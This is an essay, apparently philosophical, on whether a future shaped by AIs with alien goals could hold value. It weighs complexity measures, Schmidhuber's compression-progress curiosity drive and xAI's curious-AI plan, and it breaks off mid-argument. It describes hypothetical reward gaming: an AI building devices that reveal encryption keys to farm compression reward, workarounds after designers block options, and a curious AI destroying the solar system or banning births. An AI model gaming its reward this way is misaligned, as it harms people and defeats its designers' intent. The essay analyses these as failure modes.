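Suppose five elements of value score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Their average is 0.72, but if values multiply, as in Yudkowsky's examples, the total is 0. Raising the last score to 0.5 gives a product of 0.33, and raising it to 0.9 gives 0.59. Multiplication alone therefore makes a missing value disastrous but a slightly distorted one only somewhat harmful. To argue that a small distortion makes the future worthless, Yudkowsky's side also needs something like extremal Goodhart.

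Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies a similar model to futures in which humanity survives. If five factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, their expected average is 0.5, but their expected product is about 0.03. Even a future that beats three-quarters of the others has a product of only about 0.034. Alien drives that aren't directed at any of the five factors could easily do worse than random draws.

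### A hundred chances instead of one

Dividing the universe among many alien drives could help even if each one is very unlikely to aim at something worthwhile. Suppose each drive has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so. If a single drive gets the whole universe, there is a 0.1% chance that the universe is entirely worthwhile. If 100 drives get 1% each, there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one is worthwhile, but that drive will usually have only 1% of the resources. Which universe is better depends on how value increases with the amount of resources that go to something worthwhile. The table gives the expected value of each universe as a share of the best possible value.

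| How value rises with well-used resources | One drive | 100 drives |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| With the square root | 0.1% | 0.97% |
| Full value once 1% of resources are well used | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If value rises in proportion to the share of the universe used well, dividing the universe among many drives changes the risk but not the average. If value rises with the square root of that share, using 1% of the universe well gives 10% of the possible value, and dividing the universe among 100 drives does about ten times better on average than giving it all to one. The last row is an extreme case of a view with an upper limit on value. Forethought points out that such a view requires only getting things right "rarely, but enough".

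The same essay gives a reason to doubt that the lower rows apply. The reachable universe is probably a tiny part of the whole, and alien civilisations may exist in the rest. If extra good counts for less the more good there is anywhere, our region is too small to noticeably change the total. Value within the region then rises almost in proportion to the good it contains, so dividing it has no advantage. The advantage remains for someone who judges the region separately from everything outside it, though Forethought thinks such views have serious problems of their own.

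The model doesn't include intricacy as a factor. If every goal is equally likely to be worthwhile, a hundred AIs that each fill their share with copies of a different plain object have the same prospects as a hundred that build elaborate cities. Intricacy would matter only if intricate goals were more likely to include something good, which might be true but would need a separate argument.

The drives' chances of being worthwhile also have to be independent. If one company trained all 100 AIs in the same way, their drives might all be worthwhile or all be worthless, and then 100 drives would be no better than one on any row. A single AI with 100 drives may in effect have only one chance if one drive can always use another galaxy and so gets nearly all the galaxies, as in the earlier example of the ten goals.

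Some drives could make things worse than nothing. Suppose each drive is as likely to produce something terrible, such as suffering, as something good. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a rough personal estimate that bad things deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. With a weight of 4, the universe with one drive has an expected value of −0.3%. If the value of good things grows with the square root of their amount, and the badness of bad things grows in proportion to theirs, the universe with 100 drives has an expected value of about +0.57%. If both grow with the square root, its expected value is about −2.9%, because 100 drives have many more chances to include a bad one. Forethought finds it plausible that there is no limit to how bad things can get, since making a dystopia bigger always seems to make it worse. That supports counting bad things in proportion, which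 favours the divided universe.

Having several owners also makes threats possible, whereas a paperclip maximizer that owned everything would have nobody to threaten. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives an example in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand concessions from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals.

### What the neighbours add

People who like the idea of many AIs probably picture them interacting rather than living in 100 sealed compartments. Carlsmith considers a complex ecosystem of staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers that fight and trade, and asks how much better that would be than a monoculture. He suspects that many people expect agents who "rub up against each other" to create something healthier than any of them would alone. But he hasn't found a strong explanation of why this would make the future better for someone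 whose own values have no share of the power. He also wonders whether rivals would stop one another from optimizing to the extreme, so that each got most, but not all, of what it could, but he struggles to think of a convincing example.

Trade is a possible explanation. Forethought describes "hybrid goods", which satisfy two sets of values with the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are blissful and wise.

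An agreement between the AIs could make the universe much more valuable. Suppose one AI's half scores 0.9 on the first four of the five elements of value and 0 on the fifth, while the other's half scores 0 on the first four and 0.9 on the fifth. If the value of each place is the product of its scores, both halves are worth nothing. If the AIs agree to provide both sets of goods everywhere without diluting either, every place scores 0.9 on all five elements, and the universe is worth about 0.59. The AIs could agree to this even if neither values the combination for its own sake.

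This works only if the AIs' drives include pieces of what people value. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, a cross between the two is no better than either. Forethought also expects little gain from trade when both sides value each extra unit of resources as much as the last and each has a very specific best use for it, because a compromise would then be a poor substitute for both uses. Similar goals can make trade harder. Two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship can serve both gods.

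Everyday life may make a world of many goals look safer than it is. A reader who replied to Carlsmith noted that ordinary population growth constantly adds people who don't share our values and reduces our share of power. Yet the reader doubted that an Earth with 800 million people would be better than one with 8 billion, even from a selfish point of view. The reader thought much the same could be true of AIs that live alongside humans, as long as they weren't warlike and didn't band together against us. But newcomers can benefit the people already here because those people are around to trade with them and learn from them, and in C no humans are left to do either.

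Soares thinks much of the value of alien civilisations might come from their interaction with ours. He suspects the future would be better if we met aliens than if we were alone, even though humans would control fewer stars. In a universe shared by humans and ant people, he expects the vast majority of the value to come from the humans and from contact between the two groups. He guesses the ants' region would still be better than empty space, and calls it "cool, at least". C has no human region and no contact with humans, so its value has to come from the alien minds and what they do for one another.

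## A universe of random noise, and how complexity is measured

A simpler argument for the intricate universe, C, is that it is more complex and that complexity always makes a universe better. This argument doesn't depend on alien minds. We can test it by imagining a third AI whose only goal is disorder. It grinds up every star and planet it can reach and tosses a coin to decide where each speck goes. No two large regions of the result are alike, and nobody could describe it fully without listing nearly every toss. By that measure no universe could be more complex, yet few people would prefer it to the universe of paperclips. Anyone who thinks C is better because it is more complex therefore needs a measure of complexity that doesn't rank this universe highest.

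### Zeros, coin tosses and pi

The mathematician Claude Shannon measured how uncertain the outcome of a process is. If each outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the Shannon entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so a million tosses have a million bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is easier to predict, so its entropy is lower, at about 0.47 bits per toss. A process with only one possible outcome has an entropy of zero, whatever that outcome is. A press that always prints *Hamlet* therefore has the same entropy as one that always prints blank pages.

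The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. It is a property of the object, not of the process that produced it. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long objects, because a program in one language can include a translator for another, which adds only a fixed number of bits.

Three strings of a million bits each show how K, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string, works. The first string is all zeros. Its program needs only an instruction to print zeros and the number to print. One million takes 20 bits to write in binary, so K is about 20 plus a small constant. The second string records a million tosses of a fair coin. There are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.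 K is therefore almost certainly about a million. The third string is the first million binary digits of pi. It looks as random as the coin tosses, but a short program can calculate it, so K is about 20 plus a somewhat larger constant than for the zeros.

The coin tosses score much higher on both measures. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, argue that a measure of complexity should instead be low for both simple and random objects, and high only for "interesting" objects that are neither. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take many bits to describe, but the process that makes the gas doesn't favor one arrangement over another. If higher Kolmogorov complexity made a universe better, a paperclip maximizer could improve its universe by warming the paperclips,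 because the motion of hotter atoms takes more bits to describe.

Even 10⁸⁰ random bits, roughly one for each atom in the observable universe, would almost certainly be too few to contain all of Shakespeare. At 8 bits per character, they would probably contain any given phrase of 33 characters, but the chance that they contain a given phrase of 50 characters is about 1 in 10⁴⁰. This weakens the defense of the noisy universe on the grounds that enough random data contains everything.

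### Measuring work, or measuring pattern

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure based on how much work it takes to make an object from a short description. He called it logical depth:

depth(*x*) = the shortest running time of any program that outputs *x* and has at most K(*x*) + *c* bits

The small allowance *c* keeps the result from depending too heavily on one exact program. On this measure the zeros and the coin tosses both score low. The best program for the tosses contains them and copies them out, which takes about a million steps. Pi scores higher because its program has to do arithmetic. Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, give pi as an example of a string with great depth, but it's not a very impressive one, since a somewhat longer program lets an ordinary computer produce those million digits in under a second.

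Depth measures what has happened in a system. Bennett (1994) rejects the ability to run any program as a measure of complexity because it describes only what a system could do. A universe tiled with computers could calculate almost anything, but it would be shallow if the computers had a simple design and had never been switched on.

Depth also follows a "slow growth law". According to *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Vidal and Delahaye infer that organized complexity takes a long time to mature. But the law measures time in steps of computation, so an AI with fast enough hardware might need far fewer years than evolution did.

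Sophistication, an idea that goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov himself, separates an object's pattern from its accidents. It uses a description in two parts. The first specifies a set *A* that contains the object, and the second picks the object out of the set, which takes log₂|*A*| bits. Sophistication is the length of the first part when the whole description is about as short as possible:

soph(*x*) = the smallest K(*A*) for which K(*A*) + log₂|*A*| ≤ K(*x*) + *c*

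For the coin tosses, *A* can be the set of all strings of a million bits. That set has a very short description, so the tosses have low sophistication. Pi does too, because its entire description is short, so the first part must also be short. The calculation that gives pi its depth doesn't affect its sophistication.

Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to construct one is rather exotic. Aaronson and colleagues argue that a cup of coffee will never become highly sophisticated, however elaborate its swirls of cream. If a short program that uses some randomness generates an object, "a typical output of this program" describes nearly all of the object's pattern. The same argument seems to cover a living planet, provided the laws of physics and the early state of the universe have short descriptions, so every difference between a condor and a cactus would count as random.

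### Cream in a cup of coffee

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity they could estimate in their experiment. They chose what they call apparent complexity, the information left in an object after it is blurred. Blurred coin tosses become an even grey, which takes very little information to describe.

The simulation represents a cup of coffee as a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the main version, each step swaps one cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle. In a second version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of them can share a cell.

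The researchers estimated entropy by compressing the grid with gzip, an ordinary file compression program, and recording the size of the compressed file. To estimate apparent complexity, they replaced each cell with the average of the square around it, sorted these averages into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream, and then compressed the result. Entropy rose as the liquids mixed. Apparent complexity rose while the cream was spreading unevenly through the coffee, then fell as the mixture became uniform.

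The maximum entropy grew with the area of the grid, but the peak complexity grew only with its width. A cup ten times as wide and tall would hold about 100 times as much entropy, but only ten times as much complexity. It would also take about 100 times as long to reach peak complexity.

Some of this complexity was an artifact of sorting cells into categories. Where cream shaded smoothly into coffee, tiny fluctuations pushed cells back and forth across the boundary between two categories, which made the compressed file larger. The team switched to seven categories and gave cells near a boundary the most common value in their row. Complexity still rose and fell in the main version, but the curve became much flatter in the second.

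The flatter curve agrees with theory. When the particles do not interact, the width of the grid, *n*, and the number of steps, *t*, are enough to predict the blurred picture. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most log₂(*n*) + log₂(*t*) plus a constant, or about 20 bits plus the constant for a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps. The team had no proof that the main version becomes complex. The size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on complexity, because a much shorter description might exist.

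The real universe seems to follow the same curve. It began as a smooth, hot plasma, and in about 10¹⁰⁰ years it should be a thin scatter of particles, with stars, planets and galaxies only in between. Someone who values complexity therefore has to say when in a universe's history it counts. If only the final state matters, C ties with the simple universe, S, and with any future that humans might have built. If the peak matters, a short burst of intricacy could beat a long, moderately complex history. Adding up complexity over time could reverse that ranking.

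### How three universes score

The table compares equal amounts of matter and leaves out the random motion of atoms. The entries are rough judgments because no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth or sophistication for every object.

| Measure | Tiled universe | Noisy universe | Living planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | Low | Highest | In between |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Low | Highest | In between |
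| Logical depth | About that of one tile | Low | Probably high |
| Sophistication | Probably low | Low | Probably low |
| Apparent complexity | Low | Low | High |

Only logical depth and apparent complexity give the ranking that most people would want, and logical depth doesn't always do so, because the tile that the AI repeats across the universe could itself be deep. The tile might be a perfect paperclip that took 17,000 years of research, as in the earlier example, or it might be a great novel.

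Vidal and Delahaye point out that two identical books in one library together have almost the same depth as one, because copying takes little work. They also list other ways to total the depth of a universe, and the choice of method can determine whether S or C has the greater total. Suppose each universe has 1,000 places. In S, every place holds a copy of the same object, with a depth of 100. In C, each place holds an unrelated object with a depth of 10.

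| What counts | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the whole universe | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| Sum of the depths of all places | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Depth of the shallowest place | 100 | 10 |
| Depth of the deepest place | 100 | 10 |
| Product of the depths of all places | 100¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

C ranks highest only on the first line. Vidal and Delahaye see arguments for all five and don't choose between them, so even someone who is sure that depth is good may not know which universe to prefer.

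### Depth as a final value

In *Digital Afterlives*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart (2017) is sure that intrinsic value is "something like depth". His argument starts from Gottfried Leibniz, who ranked possible universes by their perfection, which increases with order and variety together. The string of zeros lacks variety, and the coin tosses lack order. Steinhart thinks Leibniz's perfection looks much like logical depth. Since depth can always increase, he rejects Leibniz's belief that our universe is the best possible one. In his ranking, an empty universe comes last, and every universe has others above it.

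If Steinhart is right, C is better than S whenever it is deeper. But his argument relies on Leibniz, and it can persuade only people who already think that order and variety are what make a universe good. Vidal and Delahaye start from things people already treasure, such as living beings, works of art and scientific theories. All of these took a long time to make and would be hard to make again. Depth also explains why losing the last copy of a book is worse than losing one of a hundred, and why the last members of a species deserve special care.

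The theory works less well for people. Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that, if applied strictly, it would make a genius worth more than an average person. They recommend equal rights anyway, because the alternative would cause serious social and political difficulties. That may be wise, but it means that depth alone doesn't determine how much a person matters.

People might also value deep things for other reasons. If someone found a short program that generated the condor's entire genome in a few seconds, the genome would turn out to have been shallow. Few people would conclude that condors had never been worth protecting. Depth may be a sign that something is valuable, as a long queue is a sign that a restaurant is good.

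Some deep objects also look worthless. Vidal and Delahaye say that Bitcoin's blockchain, the shared record of all payments in the currency, has great depth, and they present it as a practical link between depth and intrinsic value. A sceptic could use the same example against them. The computers that maintain the record make enormous numbers of guesses until one passes an arbitrary test. This makes the record hard to forge, but nobody wants the guesses for their own sake. It would be odd to prefer a galaxy of such records, with no payments to protect and nobody to make them, to a meadow.

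A deep universe could also be cruel. In *Heavenly Computation*, a review of Steinhart's 2014 book, Proudfoot (2016) reports his view that the best universes contain "the most suffering" and "the most evil". She replies that this isn't her idea of heaven, and that if he is right, perhaps we should hope for extinction. She also quotes Steinhart's answer that "Digitalists are not hedonists". In his later book *Believing in Dawkins*, he ranks possible universes by complexity and therefore by intrinsic value. He also draws on the biologist Richard Dawkins for a Stoic picture of nature in which suffering and happiness are neither good nor bad. A defender of depth could avoid the cruelty by subtracting suffering from a universe's value, but then depth would no longer be the only thing that matters.

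### Blurring and extremes

Apparent complexity has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how much someone chooses to blur. From far enough away the Earth looks like a single dot, and a checkerboard turns grey once the blur is wider than its squares. Aaronson and colleagues take the problem seriously, but argue that physics makes some choices more natural than others. Particles affect their neighbours, for example, so it makes sense to average over neighbouring cells. That is a good reason for a physicist who wants to predict how cream spreads, but a much weaker reason to think that details below a certain size have no value, since those details could include a civilisation of microscopic creatures.

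Even with blurring, the best universe on this measure is still random noise, but with bigger grains. An AI that wanted as much apparent complexity as possible could toss a coin for each block of matter instead of each speck, and make the blocks slightly larger than the blur. The pattern would survive the blurring and would be almost impossible to compress.

The same problem came up in a 2026 discussion on LessWrong about whether AI should replace humanity. A critic of the idea complained that people keep using scientific terms to name what has value, and that maximizing any of these quantities gives an absurd result. Kolmogorov complexity is highest when everything is random, entropy when everything is a dispersed gas, and negentropy, the opposite of entropy, when everything sits motionless at absolute zero. One of the critic's opponents, who could imagine good ways for AI to succeed us,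 agreed on this point and distrusted any formula that ranks a uniform gas cloud or a giant random matrix highest.

More refined formulas have strange maxima of their own. Light-cone complexity, which Aaronson and colleagues also discuss, measures how much information the past of each point in space and time gives about its future:

I(past : future) = H(past) + H(future) − H(past, future)

If complexity is measured by how much a universe's past helps predict its future, noise that changes completely at every moment scores low, while noise that hardly ever changes scores very high. An AI could therefore do extremely well by generating random noise once and then freezing it. To maximize logical depth instead, it might fill the universe with the output of the slowest short programs it could find, whatever they calculated.

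These examples count against a formula as a complete account of value, but complexity could still be one good thing among several. Maximizing happiness also has a strange result, the universe of orgasmium that Dai imagined, but some hedonists would accept that, while hardly anyone would accept frozen noise. A more plausible view is that complexity improves a universe only in combination with something else, such as minds that can enjoy or understand it, in which case C's intricacy is worth nothing if nobody is there.

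## Schmidhuber's AI that is rewarded for learning to compress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that data interests an observer for as long as the observer is learning to describe it more briefly. Whether something complex is interesting therefore depends on the mind observing it. An agent in a dark room gets bored because it soon has nothing left to learn, and so does an agent watching white noise, because it takes in plenty of information but never finds a pattern. An AI with this drive would be bored by both the tiled universe and the noisy one, so it looks like a good candidate for building the intricate universe, C.

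### A reward for saving bits

Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it does and observes. A compressor looks for shorter descriptions of this history, and a learning algorithm picks the actions that should lead to the most reward. The reward for curiosity is the number of bits that the compressor saves when it improves:

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

C is the length in bits of the program that reproduces the history. Both compressors have to describe the same history, including the latest observation, because otherwise the new data would lengthen the description and hide what the agent had learned. The difference between the two lengths is called compression progress. Suppose an agent needs 1,000,000 bits to describe its history, then notices that half of what it sees mirrors the other half and now needs only 600,000, so its reward is 400,000. The next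 day it still needs 600,000 bits for the same data, so its reward is zero.

Schmidhuber calls data more beautiful to an observer who needs fewer bits to encode it, and interesting while the observer is still learning to encode it in fewer bits. A face can therefore stay beautiful to someone who no longer finds it interesting because they have stopped learning to compress it further.

Schmidhuber thinks this drive explains much of science and culture. Newton's law of gravity let people replace long records of falling apples with a short formula. Listeners avoid songs they have just heard ten times and songs whose rhythm and harmony make no sense to them, and choose songs with new patterns they can learn. Which patterns they can learn depends on the listener, which he thinks is why Schönberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied its rules. Jokes work by revealing an unnoticed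 connection between familiar ideas, so the ideas can be described more briefly together than separately. When he learned to juggle as an adult, he saw an "idiotic grin" in the mirror whenever he improved.

These are anecdotes. To test them properly, Schmidhuber suggests asking people who are learning to predict a sequence how rewarding they find it, and checking whether the reward peaks when they are improving fastest. His theory also leaves out much of what people enjoy in art, such as a song that someone loves because it was playing during their first kiss.

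In this paper, curiosity is mainly a means of getting outside rewards. Those rewards are often rare, and an agent that explores for its own satisfaction will probably understand the world better when it needs to. Schmidhuber explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

### The box that reveals its key

Schmidhuber apparently went further at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI in New York. According to LessWrong's *unforeseen maximum*, a reference entry on badly chosen goals, he proposed compression progress as the "best and most moral utility function" for an AI, and expected it to produce science and art. Yudkowsky answered from the audience that the AI would instead build devices that make up secret keys, encrypt very regular strings of 0s and 1s, and then reveal the keys to the AI. He tells the same story in a 2016 talk, transcribed as *AI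 Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Neither account comes from Schmidhuber, and his paper doesn't call the drive moral. But the objection holds against anyone who would make compression progress an AI's only goal.

Suppose a device encrypts a billion zeros with a 256-bit key. To an observer with limited computing power and no key, the result looks like a billion coin tosses, and the shortest description the observer can find is about a billion bits long. Once the device reveals the key, the observer can describe the data with the key, 30 bits for the number of zeros, and a decryption program that it has to store only once. Not counting the program, this saves 999,999,714 bits.

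The next device uses a new key and yields just as much reward. After a million devices, the AI has received about 10¹⁵ bits of reward, and the keys take up 32 megabytes of its memory.

For comparison, Schmidhuber estimates that a brain could store about 100,000 bits of sensory data per second for a lifetime of three billion seconds, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. A perfect explanation of everything one person ever saw, heard and felt could save at most that many bits. The AI can save as many with 300,000 devices. A laptop can encrypt the billion bits for each device in less than a second, so encrypting the data for all of them would take under four days.

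Hardly anything could give an observer more reward than the devices do. An observer that can always store new data uncompressed can't save more bits in total than it takes in, and the devices turn more than 99.9999% of those bits into reward. Science yields less, because some of what a telescope records is already predictable and some is noise that nobody will ever compress.

The device has to choose the key, because an AI that chose it would know the short description from the start. Knowing that the data will turn out to be zeros doesn't spoil the reward, because until the AI has the key, it still can't reproduce the string from anything much shorter. Schmidhuber's agent looks for data that it can't compress yet but expects to compress later, and a device that releases its key on a timer provides such data.

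A person would soon get bored of these boxes. The formula doesn't include that kind of boredom, since it counts only bits saved. So the AI has reason to cover the universe with identical boxes that turn noise into monotony, even though its drive was supposed to steer it away from both. That is a version of S, the simple universe, and by Schmidhuber's definition the AI would find it about as interesting as anything could be.

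### Why a smarter AI doesn't help

There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. An observer with unlimited computing power could do it immediately and find the key that turns the string into zeros. It would already have the short description before the device revealed the key, so it would gain nothing from being shown it. Even before then, the string's Kolmogorov complexity was only a few hundred bits plus a constant.

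But an observer that immediately found the shortest description of everything would never make progress on anything, including gravity. Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about observers with limited computing power, and a long enough key can fool any such observer. Doubling the key to 512 bits squares the number of possible keys and uses only 256 more bits of the AI's memory per box.

The formula treats Newton's law and a key alike, because both give a limited observer a shorter description that an unlimited one would already have. But the law also covers moons, tides and apples that haven't fallen yet, whereas a key explains only one string that a machine scrambled on purpose. A designer could reward only patterns that turn up in many places, but the AI might then build a thousand boxes that share a key.

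### Counting computing time, and other repairs

Moshe Looks, then at Google, tried to fix this problem in a two-page paper, *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). He credits a similar objection to Steve Rayhawk. In Rayhawk's version, a random number generator expands a secret seed of *n* bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. The sequence appears random until the agent reads the seed, after which the agent can compress it to *n* bits plus the generator's code. Looks thinks most people would find this progress very uninteresting.

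One repair is to charge the agent for computing time. Schmidhuber's paper offers a measure that does this:

cost = program length + log₂(running time)

Halving a program's running time counts the same as shortening the program by one bit. The agent can now consider a program that contains only the start of the sequence and tries every possible secret until one fits. This program is short but slow, and its slowness adds few bits because only the logarithm of the running time counts. The table gives rough totals in bits for Rayhawk's sequence with *n* = 30, which is also about a billion bits long, and for the encrypted zeros, leaving out the fixed parts of the programs.

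| Description | Random sequence, 30-bit seed | Encrypted zeros, 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole string | About a billion | About a billion |
| Program that searches for the secret | 65 | 520 |
| Program that contains the secret | 60 | 286 |

If the agent already has the search program, learning the secret saves only 5 bits in one case and 234 in the other. Looks also finds that the gain from a seed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. But he points out that the theory is meant for agents that don't have the computing power for such searches. A laptop could quickly find a 30-bit seed, but nothing could find the 256-bit key, so the agent can't run the search program to check that it works. Its best usable description is still the copy, and the reward from the box is again nearly a billion bits. The designer could let the agent count a program that it can't run, but then the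 agent would be accepting explanations that it could never expand into the data.

Looks prefers to weight the data, so that the AI would be rewarded for compressing books or pictures of faces but not pseudorandom sequences. He thinks people already work this way, since even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience. This blocks the simplest boxes, but it also means that whoever sets the weights mostly decides what is good. And the AI could still look for secrets in heavily weighted data, such as endless novels in which a hidden key determines every character's name and birthday. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. After a designer forbids the best option, the next best is often similar to it.

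Another restriction would be to reward the AI only for learning to compress data that it didn't make. That would rule out the boxes, but also painting and most experiments. Schmidhuber stresses that artists and physicists both create data with undiscovered patterns. Physicists build particle accelerators, for example, to produce data they hope to compress. To allow accelerators but forbid the boxes, someone has to decide which patterns are worth discovering.

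Looks's other caveat is about timing. A standard model of patience multiplies a reward *r* that is *t* days away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. People and many animals behave more as if the reward were worth *r*/(1 + *t*), which makes them change their minds as rewards get closer. Offered 5 units today or 8 tomorrow, a person who discounts this way values them at 5 and 4 and takes the 5. If both offers are ten days further off, the values are about 0.45 and 0.67, and the person plans to wait for the 8. When the day comes, they take the 5 after all. Looks suggests that people like art that limits how quickly they can make discoveries, even if they learn less from it in total, because they can't trust themselves to go slowly.

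People who read the last page of a detective novel first may well be impatient. But impatience would give the AI even more reason to build the boxes, because they reward it almost immediately. Limiting the AI's daily reward would stop the boxes from yielding more than science does, but they would still be the more dependable way to reach the limit, so the AI would have no reason to prefer science.

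The LessWrong entry also mentions AIs that don't maximize any goal, but notes that this isn't enough by itself, because a plan can score well enough and still be bad. An AI that needed only moderate compression progress might do some science, or might build a few boxes and stop.

### Predicting where progress will come from

Schmidhuber returned to the subject with his colleague Vincent Herrmann in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026). An AI that makes its own training tasks has to decide which ones to study before it knows what they will teach it, and it can count the bits it has saved only afterwards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as the compression progress that an observer can expect from further effort.

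Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the shortest program that can print, within a given number of steps, both a new object and what the observer already knows. As the number of steps rises, the program's length stays level for stretches and drops whenever the extra steps uncover a pattern. They want to know whether the earlier drops and level stretches help predict the next drop.

The answer depends on what kinds of objects the world contains, so they compare three priors, which are assumptions about how likely each object is before anyone looks at it. The Length Prior makes short strings likely, regardless of their content. The Algorithmic Prior makes strings likely if a short program prints them. The Speed Prior also requires the program to be fast.

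Under the Length Prior and the Algorithmic Prior, the chance of another drop roughly halves each time the observer allows patterns one bit more complex and finds nothing. After ten such bits it is about one in a thousand, apart from a correction that depends on the length of the string. Further progress is more likely under the Algorithmic Prior. If the best description so far is 100 bits longer than the most complex pattern the observer has tried, another drop is about 99 times as likely as under the Length Prior, and the expected progress is about 2,475 times as great. Under the Speed Prior the observer should expect practically nothing more, because it would already have found an easy pattern. How recently the last drop came matters far more than how large it was, but many practical systems rely on size.

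The proofs measure effort with the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the results don't directly cover real machines. To check them on a realistic scale, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain size in three very simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The systems had about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion such programs. Recent progress again predicted more progress, and the Speed Prior was less pessimistic than in theory.

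These are the outputs of tiny programs, very unlike the data that a telescope or a large neural network handles. In an earlier version of the paper, in *Position*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) warn that the result is highly sensitive to which objects the world contains. They suspect that living things and the weather give a curious learner more to discover than any of the three priors do, because each discovery there leads to new puzzles. If C were like that, its inhabitants might keep learning for a very long time.

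None of this answers Yudkowsky, because it is about where to look for progress and he was asking whether the progress is any good. The new heuristic gives an AI some protection against the boxes. Before the key arrives, the curve for an encrypted string is long and flat, so an AI that relied only on the curve would give up and study something else. But an AI that built the box knows when the key is coming, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that an experienced agent can use its knowledge of what an object contains. They also say that the most interesting case is a new object that allows a shorter description of what the observer has already stored, and a key is a very clear example of this.

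### How much a saved bit is worth

A person can agree with Yudkowsky about the boxes and still think that compression progress has some value for its own sake. Many objective list theories count knowledge as a good, and finding a pattern in what looked like a mess is a large part of gaining it. His example shows that *maximizing* this one quantity would be a disaster. In the 2016 talk he uses the example mainly to warn that people who propose a goal for an AI imagine the ways to achieve it that they would like, and miss the strange one that scores highest.

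The example does rule out the version of the milder claim in which every saved bit is worth the same. All the measurements of planets and falling bodies that Newton could have consulted would fit easily into a billion bits, so on that version opening one box would be a greater achievement than discovering gravity. Anyone who values compression progress therefore has to value some of it much more than the rest, and can't decide which by counting bits. The learning that goes on in C may count in its favour, but how much depends on what its inhabitants are learning about.

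Curiosity could also be a small part of an AI's goal. In Schmidhuber's paper, a designer can add the curiosity reward to an external reward, such as one for finishing a task. If the two are simply added, the reward from building boxes would soon outweigh the reward for the task, since the AI can always build another box. A firm limit on the curiosity reward would prevent that, and then whether the AI produced anything worthwhile would depend mostly on the task.

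## xAI's plan for a curious AI, and what curious agents do in experiments

Elon Musk thinks a curious AI would be good for people, whereas Schmidhuber's might fill the universe with boxes of encrypted zeros. When Musk described the goals of his new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His reason was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He doubted that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together were as interesting as we are.

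If Musk is right, a curious AI would make a better universe than C, the intricate universe, because humans would still be in it. If he is wrong, a curious AI might make C or something much worse.

### An AI that wants to know what happens next

Musk has kept to this argument. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that when xAI launched its model Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors, defines truth seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality".

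Musk gave a fuller version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, so it will want more intelligence in the universe, and more kinds of it. It will also be curious about where humanity is going, so it will want humanity to continue. Musk doesn't expect people to control something with a million times their intelligence. He also calls his predictions "only probabilities".

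People will do well under this plan only if developers can make an AI curious, the AI finds humans more interesting than anything it could put in their place, and the most interesting thing it can do with humans is leave them free and well.

### Making an AI curious

Developers can't write a goal directly into a modern AI. They reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Scott Alexander explained the problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), three days after Musk's talk. Suppose xAI rewards an AI for acting curious, and the AI goes off to find lost Mayan cities and study the icy moons of Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it could destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Or it might be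 curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because new people would make things more complicated.

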